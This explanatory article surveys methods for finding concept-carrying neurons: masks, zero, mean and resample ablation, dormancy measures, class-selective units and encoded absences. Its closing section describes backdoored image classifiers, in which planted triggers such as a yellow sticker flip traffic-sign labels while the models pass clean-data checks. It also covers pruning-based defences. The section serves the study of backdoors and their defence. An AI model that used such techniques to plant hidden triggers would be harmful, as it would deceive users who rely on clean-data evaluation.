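# Finding the few neurons that carry a concept: masks, ablation and dormant units

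## Neurons, masks, ablation and what "dormant" means

A neural network is a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers until the last layer gives useful outputs, such as the class of an image or the next word of a text. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between, so a researcher who wants to know how a network tells dogs from cats or picks a plural verb has to find the neurons that behaviour depends on. Occasionally, a few of them matter far more than the rest.

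Researchers search for a candidate set of neurons by leaving some neurons alone and overwriting others, then test the candidates by removing them and measuring how the output changes. The target concept is a property or class defined by labelled examples or by a contrast between two kinds of input. The neurons are in intermediate layers, meaning any layer between the input and the final output. Some of them may do nothing on ordinary inputs. Researchers call such neurons "dormant", "silent", "dead" or "inactive", but different authors use these terms for different things.

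### What counts as a neuron

In the simplest kind of layer, a neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The classic choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1 computes a sum of 4 on the input (3, 1), so its activation is 4. On (1, 3) the sum is −2, so its activation is 0.

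A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the next layer, so deleting it and its connections would not change the network's output for that input. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) builds its method on this fact and distinguishes silent neurons from dead ones. A neuron is silent on an input if its activation there is zero, though it may fire on other inputs, and it is dead if its activation is zero on every input. Nobody can check every possible input, so in practice "dead" means silent on every input in some large dataset.

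Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s, slide small filters over every position of a picture. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, known as a feature map or channel. Szymanski and colleagues point out that a convolutional layer is an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero and groups of neurons share the rest, so strictly speaking every position on the grid is its own neuron. Researchers mostly treat the whole channel as one unit, since all its positions respond to the same pattern. They then have to choose whether the channel's activation is the average over the grid, the maximum, or something else.

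The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons), which process each word position separately. An MLP block expands its input vector *x* into a longer list of hidden coordinates, often four times as long, and then projects that list back down. Each hidden coordinate is a neuron. For a plain block the output is

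$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i, \qquad a_i(x) = \phi(k_i \cdot x + c_i)$$

where *φ* is the nonlinear function, *kᵢ* and *cᵢ* are the neuron's incoming weights and bias, *vᵢ* is its vector of outgoing weights, and *b* is a constant. The contribution of neuron *i* is therefore the single term *aᵢ(x)vᵢ*: a number that depends on the input, times a fixed direction. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) reads this as a lookup table, in which *kᵢ* is a key that matches some pattern in the text and *vᵢ* is the value that the match retrieves. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes the block out as the same kind of sum. Many newer models compute *aᵢ* as a product of two such terms (a gated MLP), but the output is still a sum over neurons. That is convenient, because removing a neuron removes exactly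 one term.

### The search as a choice of mask

A mask is a vector *m* with one entry per neuron. An entry of 1 leaves the neuron alone, and an entry of 0 replaces its activation *hᵢ* with some other value *rᵢ*:

$$h_i' = m_i h_i + (1 - m_i)\, r_i$$

Finding the neurons behind a concept then becomes the optimisation problem of choosing, from all masks that keep at most *k* neurons, the one that best preserves the network's behaviour on the concept. (One can also look for at most *k* neurons whose replacement does the most damage, which may give a different answer.) Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, set up the problem in essentially this form, with a 0-or-1 gate on every channel, though they wanted to make image classifiers smaller rather than explain them.

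Trying every mask is infeasible. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but about 8.25 trillion sets of five and about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. At a million sets per second, testing the sets of five would take about three months and the sets of ten about eight billion years. With no limit on size, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ masks, a number with 302 digits. Real networks are bigger than this, and Molchanov and colleagues count 4,224 channels in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, which gives 2⁴²²⁴ masks.

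Every practical search is therefore approximate. A greedy search finds the single best neuron, then the best companion for it, and so on; for ten neurons out of 1,000 that takes 9,955 evaluations. An attribution score takes even less computation, because it estimates each neuron's influence without removing any. Molchanov and colleagues derive one from a first-order Taylor expansion. If *C* is the loss, the error that training minimises, then setting *hᵢ* to zero changes the loss by roughly −*hᵢ* ∂*C*/∂*hᵢ*. The score is the absolute value of this product of activation and gradient, and one backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron.

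The shortcut assumes that the loss changes linearly as a neuron's activation goes from its actual value to zero, and that neurons act independently of one another, which they don't. It also gives any neuron with zero activation a score of zero on that input, whatever effect the neuron would have if it were active.

### What to put in place of a removed neuron

Ablation means overwriting a neuron's activation and measuring the change in the output. Three choices of replacement value are common, and each can give misleading results.

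Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, which is a normal value for a ReLU neuron that is inactive most of the time. If the activation is usually around 3, though, later layers may misbehave simply because they never received such a value in training. In transformers, the disturbance spreads because all components read from and write to one shared vector, the residual stream. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, the pruned model had to keep more components under zero ablation to continue performing well. Those extra components are an artefact of the ablation method and not part of the mechanism.

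Mean ablation sets a neuron's activation to its average over a dataset. This removes the variation but keeps the neuron's constant contribution. The average may be a value the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that outputs 10 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.1. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats an example with two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, where the pair never is. The result also depends on the dataset. Averaging a "dog" neuron over dog pictures only gives a replacement value that still carries the dog signal, so the ablation removes almost nothing.

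Resample ablation replaces a neuron's value with the value it took on a different input, drawn at random. Its main attraction is that the replacement is always a value the neuron has actually taken. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means, by contrast, both take a model too far from activations it could actually have. One drawback is that the replacement value carries information about the other input, which may contradict what the untouched neurons carry about the current one. Another is that little changes if the other input also contains the target concept. When the researcher instead chooses the second input to differ from the first in only one respect, the technique is called activation patching.

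The choice of ablation method can greatly change the measured effect. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated randomly chosen attention-layer neurons in four models. The intact language model Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of these neurons ablated, its accuracy was 49.7% under mean ablation, 48.0% under zero ablation, and between 17.9% and 27.0% under resampling. Neurons in the attention layers have no ReLU-like function, and the donor inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, so the result is stronger evidence against careless resampling than against resampling from well-matched pairs. Still, it suggests that substituting real values isn't always less disruptive, since values that are realistic individually can be very unrealistic in combination.

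*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can hurt performance. It can delete information about the input, which is the effect researchers want to measure, or it can insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they replace the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences in which the model has to name the right one of two people. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much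 as resampling.

Their components were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and the problem may be smaller for single neurons. But if similar ratios hold for neurons, most of what a naive ablation measures is the disturbance. Using the best constant can also mislead. If the test set contains only dogs, the best constant can be the value that makes the network answer "dog", which makes an essential neuron look dispensable. The test inputs therefore have to include things that are not dogs.

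Zero ablation does nothing to a silent neuron, because its activation is already zero. Mean or resample ablation, though intended to remove the neuron, may activate it instead.

### Necessary sets, sufficient sets, and two neurons that hide each other

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if removing all of them together destroys it. A set is sufficient if the behaviour survives when all the *other* neurons in a stated scope are removed. If ten neurons are sufficient within one layer of 1,000, every neuron in the other layers is still working, so this is a far weaker finding than ten neurons being sufficient within the whole network.

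Both properties depend on the removal method. Both are also easy to satisfy without a limit on size, since the full layer is trivially sufficient within its own scope, so researchers look for small sets. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several senses of "smallest" for circuits (subnetworks that reproduce a behaviour). A circuit is locally minimal if dropping any one element breaks it, subset-minimal if dropping any group of elements breaks it, and cardinally minimal if no working circuit has fewer elements. Suppose three neurons contribute 1, 1 and −1, and the behaviour to reproduce is a total of 1. Dropping any one of them gives a wrong total, so the trio is locally minimal. But dropping the −1 and one of the 1s together leaves a single neuron with the right total. A search that tests removals one at a time would therefore stop at three neurons, even though one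 is enough.

Removing neurons one at a time has a worse problem. Suppose neurons A and B each output 1 on pictures of dogs, and the network answers "dog" whenever their sum is at least 1.

| Removed (set to zero) | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2 | dog |
| A | 1 | dog |
| B | 1 | dog |
| A and B | 0 | not dog |

Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both abolishes the dog class. Each neuron is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, although the pair is a necessary set. A researcher who ranks neurons by the effect of single ablations will put A and B at the bottom, alongside neurons unrelated to dogs, and discard the entire mechanism.

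A greedy pruning procedure does a little better if it recomputes the effects after each removal. It removes A as unnecessary, which makes B necessary. The resulting set of one neuron is correctly identified as sufficient, but it is misleading because the choice of B over A was arbitrary.

Mueller calls this structure overdetermination, a term from philosophy, and concludes that only testing all combinations is guaranteed to find everything. The counting above shows that there are too many combinations to test. Mueller recommends both ablating active neurons and injecting activation into inactive ones. On a picture without a dog, where A and B are both 0, setting either one to 1 produces the answer "dog", so injection finds both neurons. If the threshold were 2 instead of 1, injecting activation into one neuron would not change the answer, but ablating one when both are active would. Heimersheim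 and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, make the same point with AND and OR gates. They call the two directions noising (copying activations from a corrupted input into a clean run, to see what breaks the behaviour) and denoising (the reverse, to see what restores it).

Denoising tests a weaker kind of sufficiency than the one defined above. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer, which combines the two. Copying the neuron's clean activation into a corrupted run is enough to restore "Prize", but that activation already reflects the head's output. If the head is ablated in an ordinary run, the neuron cannot combine the two words.

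Two neurons can hide each other perfectly, as A and B do, only if the threshold is hard or at least strongly saturating. A researcher who records the sum as well as the answer can still detect A, because removing it lowers the sum from 2 to 1. Mueller concedes that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated true simultaneous redundancy in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up. But these models do have backup components that start working only when the main one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. The remaining 30% is enough to notice, but it badly understates the original component's contribution. A and B are therefore an extreme case, and milder versions of the same error are probably common.

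### Three measures of dormancy

A neuron is dormant if it is inactive, or has no effect, on a stated reference set of inputs. These are different conditions, and there are two popular ways to measure inactivity.

The simplest measure is how often the neuron fires, meaning the share of reference inputs on which its activation is above zero. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) labels a unit that never fires as dead *on the sample*, and warns that a high share of such units may mean either that training went wrong or that the sample is unrepresentative. The paper excludes both these units and those that fire on every input, because their on-off patterns are uninformative.

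Another measure looks at how strongly the neuron fires compared with its neighbours. It comes from deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the score of neuron *i* in a layer of *H* neurons as its average absolute activation over the inputs, divided by the layer's average of the same quantity:

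$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}$$

A neuron is *τ*-dormant if its score is at most *τ*. Suppose a layer has four neurons with average activations 4.0, 2.9, 1.0 and 0.1. Dividing each by the layer's mean of 2.0 gives scores of 2.0, 1.45, 0.5 and 0.05. (These average 1; the paper says the scores sum to 1, which doesn't match its formula.) The last neuron is dormant at *τ* = 0.1, the threshold in most of the paper's experiments with its remedy, but not at *τ* = 0.025, which the paper also tried. Because the score is relative to the layer's mean, the same neuron would score 0.5 in a layer with a mean of 0.2 and would not be dormant at either threshold.

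Sokar and colleagues used the score to track networks learning Atari games and found that the share of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. To find out why, they trained an image classifier on fixed labels, and the share fell. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, the share jumped at every reshuffle. Changing targets therefore seem to cause the problem, and a reinforcement learner's targets keep changing because they depend on its own estimates. Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant neurons new incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which improved game scores. Resetting random neurons, or the most active ones, made performance collapse.

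They also deleted every neuron they found dormant during training, and the agent played as well as before. The analysis used *τ* = 0, which for ReLU neurons means an output of zero on every input measured, so deleting such a neuron cannot change the network's outputs on those inputs. The experiment shows that the neurons weren't going to become active later in that training run, but it doesn't prove that dormant neurons don't matter.

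The remaining measure is a neuron's effect, which is how much the output changes when the neuron is removed. Effect is what matters for deciding whether a neuron carries a concept, and activity is only a stand-in for it. For example, a layer might have an average activation of 1, so that a neuron's mean activation equals its score, and contain three neurons with different outgoing weights to a class output.

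| Neuron | Fires on | Score | Outgoing weight | Change in class output under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% of inputs, at strength 2 | 0.02 | 5 | 10 on that 1%, otherwise 0 |
| Q | all inputs, at strength 0.05 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 on every input |
| R | all inputs, at strength 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

P and Q are dormant at *τ* = 0.1, yet Q fires on every input and both affect the class. R is the most active of the three and has no effect on the class. If the reference set contains none of the 1% of inputs on which P fires, P counts as dormant by all three measures, even though it can affect the class. The effect measure also has the problems of ablation. Q's activation is 0.05 on every input, so mean ablation replaces 0.05 with 0.05 and the measured effect is zero.

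Some evidence suggests that the disagreement matters outside invented tables. Molchanov and colleagues found that pruning channels by activation times gradient worked better than pruning by mean activation, which assumes that weak channels are unimportant. In reinforcement learning, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, found that in a more modern architecture the *τ*-dormant score picked out many neurons that were still learning well and missed many that had stopped. They score neurons by gradient size instead, but this measures whether a neuron can still learn, not whether the output depends on it now. He and Liu (2025), in *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that zero output is an incomplete criterion, and call a neuron "silent" only if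 its output and gradient are both zero. Their definition is narrower than the one used here, which concerns activation alone.

### Activations that are never quite zero

Dormancy is easy to define for ReLU neurons because they can output exactly zero. Most language models use smoother functions, such as GELU or SiLU (also known as Swish), whose outputs dip slightly below zero for negative sums and then approach zero again as the sums become more negative. At a sum of −3, ReLU gives 0, GELU gives about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. Neurons in such a network may never output exactly zero, so measuring how often they fire requires choosing a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 in absolute value, the GELU neuron in this example counts as silent, but the SiLU neuron counts as active.

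Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for calling a neuron dormant. *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents* (2025) cites Sokar and colleagues for its count of dormant neurons but gives a fixed cut-off, such as 0.00001, whereas their score is relative to the layer. With that cut-off, the four-neuron layer above has no dormant neurons. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses a separate rule for each family of functions: output near zero for ReLU, low output relative to the rest of the batch for Swish, and output near 1 or −1 for tanh. Because tanh flattens out at both ends, a tanh neuron stuck at 1 counts as effectively dead even though it is giving the largest output it can. A percentage of dormant neurons therefore means very little without the threshold, the activation function and the reference set.

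Dormancy has little to do with sparsity, although the two words often appear together. A sparse set is a small one, so three neurons that carry "dog" are sparse even if all three fire on every picture in the dataset. Dormancy is a property of a single neuron's activity or effect, and a dormant neuron may carry nothing, as is presumably true of many of the dead neurons that researchers have counted in language models. A sparse set can also contain dormant neurons. For example, an attacker can train a network so that a few neurons stay quiet until a planted trigger appears in the input. A search for a small mask can also return neurons that were silent in the unmodified network and became useful only once the mask had silenced the others.

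## Deleting class-selective units in image classifiers

If a network represents the concept "dog" in a few neurons, the obvious candidates are those that fire for dogs and little else. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups deleted such neurons from image classifiers to test whether the networks depended on them. Their results seemed to conflict, largely because the groups measured different kinds of damage.

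### The class-selectivity index

The measure at the centre of the dispute comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, who adapted it from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class and compute

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where *μ_max* is the mean for the class with the highest mean, and *μ_−max* is the mean over all the other classes. For a channel, they first average over the grid. The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit fires for one class only.

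Suppose a unit in a ten-class network has a mean activation of 3 on dogs, 1 on cats and 0.25 on each of the other eight classes. Its mean over the nine non-dog classes is 3/9, or about 0.33, so the index is (3 − 0.33)/(3 + 0.33) = 0.8. Dividing this unit's activations by 1,000 would leave the index at 0.8, but the unit would then probably count as dormant by Sokar and colleagues' layer-relative score. A dead unit gives 0/0, which Morcos and colleagues count as 0.

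They acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of how much information a unit carries about the classes. For example, a unit that fires at strength 3 on five animal classes and never on five vehicle classes separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its index is only 0.38.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues studied three kinds of network: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST's handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They deleted a unit by holding its activation at zero. In the convolutional networks, they did this to a channel's whole grid of activations. They preferred zero because replacing channels with their means did more damage in the CIFAR-10 networks. They then compared each unit's selectivity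 with how much deleting it changed the loss on the test images.

In the digit networks, the rank correlation between a unit's class selectivity and its importance to the network was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. Nearly all of the correlation came from the early layers, and the later ones showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, too, deleting selective channels did no more damage than deleting unselective ones. In a summary for general readers, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with confusing responses.

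Morcos and colleagues deleted these units as part of a larger argument about generalisation. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels as units were deleted at random. Of 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on correct labels, the five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to deletion and their channels less selective. Morcos and colleagues therefore suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance, and that studying them could mislead researchers. The evidence for harm was still only correlational. They also cautioned that they had tested selectivity for whole classes, not for features such as textures or parts of objects.

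### Damage to single classes

Loss or accuracy averaged over all classes can change little even when a network gets much worse at recognizing one of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) looked at each class separately. One of the networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained on photographs of 365 kinds of place. Deleting a single unit that responded to beds lowered its overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Deleting a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

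Both papers can be right because, with equally many test images per class, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the class drops. A 50-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. A hypothetical general-purpose unit whose deletion lowered accuracy by one point in every class would look seven times as important overall as the waterfall unit, though no class would depend on it heavily. Selectivity can therefore predict damage to single classes without predicting overall damage in the same network. Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the larger the drop in the class it affected most, and they confirmed the earlier result for overall accuracy.

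Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because some class will do badly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, deleted one rotated coordinate, and rotated back. This did less damage to the worst-hit class than deleting one of the original units, so class information is more concentrated in single units than in arbitrary combinations of them.

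Averaging can't be the whole explanation. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have only ten classes, so deleting a unit that lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points would lower overall accuracy by five points, which is hard to miss. Redundancy of the kind described earlier, where each of two neurons masks the effect of deleting the other, may account for some of the difference. Batch normalisation may also contribute. Morcos and colleagues used it in their convolutional networks by default, but the basic AlexNet had none. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, deleting single units did less damage to the worst-hit classes.

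Deleting units in groups overcomes some of the redundancy between them. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed the unit whose deletion most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. On average, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing randomly chosen units barely changed it.

The clearest experiment of this kind is the "ski resort" test by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They used VGG-16, trained on the same 365 kinds of place, and ranked the 512 units of its last convolutional layer by how much deleting each one reduced accuracy on ski resorts in the training images. Then they set groups of units to zero, without retraining, and measured accuracy on images not used for the ranking. The task was a balanced two-way choice between ski resorts and all other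 scenes, so a network that always answered "ski resort" would score 50%.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units nearly eliminates the network's ability to recognise ski resorts and barely affects anything else. Keeping only those 20 preserves most of that ability but destroys nearly everything else. The score after removing the 20 is near chance, so the other 492 units contain no effective backup. Within this layer, the set is therefore close to both necessary and sufficient, although the twelve earlier convolutional layers were intact throughout.

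The ski resort result was typical of the 365 classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Bau and colleagues also compared the units' activations with the output of a separate model that marks objects in pictures. The four units most important for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network seems to recognise the class by combining parts that other classes share, rather than by using a "ski resort" neuron. The units that best matched a nameable concept were those that mattered to many classes. The class-selectivity index can undervalue such units, since a snow detector should also fire on other snowy scenes.

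Bau and colleagues also found some support for the deletion results by altering images instead of deleting units. They changed a picture of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The change weakened the snow, mountain, house and tree units and strengthened units for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 images altered to fool the network, the units that changed most were those that the deletions had identified as important for the original class and the false one.

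Recognizing a class does not always depend on the units that fire for it. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for every class, which class deleting the unit would hurt most. It was right only 38% of the time, though that is far above chance with 365 classes.

In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues compared units' class selectivity with the effects of deleting them, using small networks trained to classify digits, Japanese characters or clothes. They computed the usual selectivity index, then a second version that replaced mean activation with the change in a class's accuracy after deletion. They then plotted the units on a map where units with similar activations lie close together. The units that fired most strongly for a class, those most selective for it, and those whose deletion affected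 it most selectively formed different patterns. Meyes and colleagues concluded that no single measure describes a unit's role. They compared the maps mostly by eye, so this is weaker evidence than the deletions in larger networks. An earlier paper, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), had also found that some units mattered to most classes, some to a few, and some to none.

### Training networks to be less selective

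Deletion shows what happens when a unit goes missing from a network that learned to work with it. It can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made this objection and trained new networks with an extra term in the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity}$$

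The mean covers the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which has to be selective. Since training minimises the loss, a negative *α* discourages selectivity and a positive *α* encourages it.

With *α* = 0, an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. At *α* = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. Accuracy did not drop back to its starting level until selectivity reached 0.12, and it fell steadily once selectivity was below roughly 0.10. Encouraging selectivity with a positive *α* reduced accuracy even at the smallest value tested, and at *α* = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

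The other networks did not show this benefit, but they too could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced mean selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percentage points. In a network similar to VGG-16, a fivefold reduction lowered accuracy by half a point.

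A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading a selective signal over many units, so that no single unit is selective but a weighted sum of them is. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum with the highest selectivity. Its selectivity generally fell as the penalty grew, so the networks weren't merely spreading the signal out. In the last two convolutional layers, however, it stayed about the same at every penalty strength. Class-selective combinations therefore remained in layers close to the output, which is also where the ski-resort units were.

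An article on the work by Meta AI (2020) discussed whether networks need selectivity to function or only produce it as a byproduct. It also reported that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to deliberately manipulated images.

These findings are consistent with the ski-resort result. A network that has learned snow and mountain units can depend on them heavily, even if another network could learn to recognise ski resorts without them. But the findings mean that failing to find a "dog" neuron is poor evidence that a network can't recognise dogs.

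### Neurons that fire when a concept is missing

The selectivity index also misses units that identify a class by not firing for it. Suppose a unit in a ten-class network fires at strength 3 on every class except dogs, where it doesn't fire at all. It separates dogs from everything else perfectly. Its highest class mean is 3 and the mean over the other nine classes is 2.67, so its index is only 0.06 and a search for selective units would discard it.

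Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. They say a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given picture if adding the concept to that picture lowers the neuron's activation. The neuron needs only a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept and a source of positive input, such as another concept or the bias.

One of their examples is telling an Irish setter from a Sussex spaniel, where it helps to confirm that a spaniel's snout is absent. A neuron might have a weight of 1 from a detector of setter-like coats and −2 from a detector of spaniel snouts. If the coat detector outputs 3 and the snout detector 0, the neuron's activation is 3. If the coat detector still outputs 3 but the snout detector outputs 2, the sum is −1 and the ReLU turns it into 0.

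Searching for high activation on spaniel snouts would miss this neuron, because snouts silence it. The common practice of inspecting the pictures that activate a neuron most would also miss the role of snouts, since those pictures would show setter-like coats and no spaniel snouts. Attribution maps, which mark the pixels that contributed to an output, have a similar problem when researchers compute them only on pictures of setters, because a missing snout has no pixels to mark. Hesse and colleagues propose looking for the pictures that give a neuron the lowest sum before the ReLU, since afterwards a strongly suppressed neuron looks the same as one that received no input. They also propose computing the attribution map for "Irish setter" on pictures of other classes as well.

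To test for encoded absences in ImageNet classifiers, researchers took the 100 pictures that most activated each channel in the last layer before the classifier and pasted a small patch into a corner of each picture. In VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. It fell to 0.94 with one of the patches that activated the channel least. This suppression was statistically significant for all 512 channels of VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a transformer trained on images.

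These counts are less dramatic than they sound, because the patches were chosen to activate the channel as little as possible, and almost any neuron with negative incoming weights could meet the definition for some pattern. The effect on predictions is more informative. For each picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues pasted in eight patches that suppressed its most important channel. This changed the answer 84% of the time, against 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. This probably underestimates the effect, since they chose the patches to suppress just one channel.

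Overlooking a network's use of a missing feature as evidence can have practical consequences. Hesse and colleagues trained a skin-lesion classifier on data in which every benign picture contained a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction, which penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign", left it only 17% accurate on malignant lesions pictured with a patch. The network still used the lack of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising the use of both the patch and its absence raised accuracy on these pictures to 43%.

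A silent neuron can therefore carry information, even though a zero adds nothing to the next layer, provided that the neuron fires on other inputs, which a dead neuron never does. Suppose the unit above that is silent only on dogs has an activation *a* of 3 on everything else, and the network computes its dog score as 3 − *a*. The score is then 3 on dogs and 0 on everything else. Setting *a* to zero changes nothing on pictures of dogs, so a researcher who tested the ablation only on those would conclude that the unit was irrelevant. On every other picture, the same ablation raises the dog score from 0 to 3, and accuracy on a two-way test like the one for ski resorts would fall to chance. Copying the unit's value of 3 from a picture of a cat into a run on a dog would also reveal the unit's effect, by lowering the dog score to 0.

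## Units that stay silent until a planted trigger appears

A neuron that fires only on inputs missing from the reference set looks dormant by every measure described earlier, even if it can strongly affect the output. Such neurons are usually hard to study because nobody knows which inputs would activate them. Backdoors are an exception. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by whoever tampered with the training. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can run the network on inputs with and without it and see which units respond.

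### Trigger neurons in a traffic-sign detector

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays an outside firm to train a network and then checks its accuracy on images the firm has never seen. Those images don't contain the trigger, so a backdoored network can pass the check. One of their backdoored networks detected US traffic signs, and its trigger was a yellow sticker about the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

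In another version, the sticker made the network choose a random wrong class. Gu and colleagues averaged the activations in this network's last convolutional layer separately for clean images and images with the sticker. Three groups of neurons fired only when the sticker was present, and the sticker did not affect the others.

In a simpler network that classified handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that were dedicated to the trigger. They found none in that layer of the traffic-sign network, perhaps because the sticker appeared at many sizes and angles and the network had to build up its detector over several layers. A search of only the first layer would therefore have missed that detector.

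The trigger neurons also still fired on stickers after part of the network was retrained. Gu and colleagues kept the convolutional layers, replaced the layers after them, and trained the new ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with stickers. For a network built the same way from an original without the backdoor, accuracy fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

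Comparing activations shows that these neurons respond to the sticker, but not that the misclassification depends on them. Testing this dependence requires removing the neurons.

### Pruning the least active units first

Someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, and so can't compare triggered with clean inputs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed a search that needs only clean data. They call a neuron dormant when its output is zero, but they rank neurons by their average activation over a set of clean inputs. They then remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit. They applied this only to the last convolutional layer, where removing a neuron meant deleting a whole channel.

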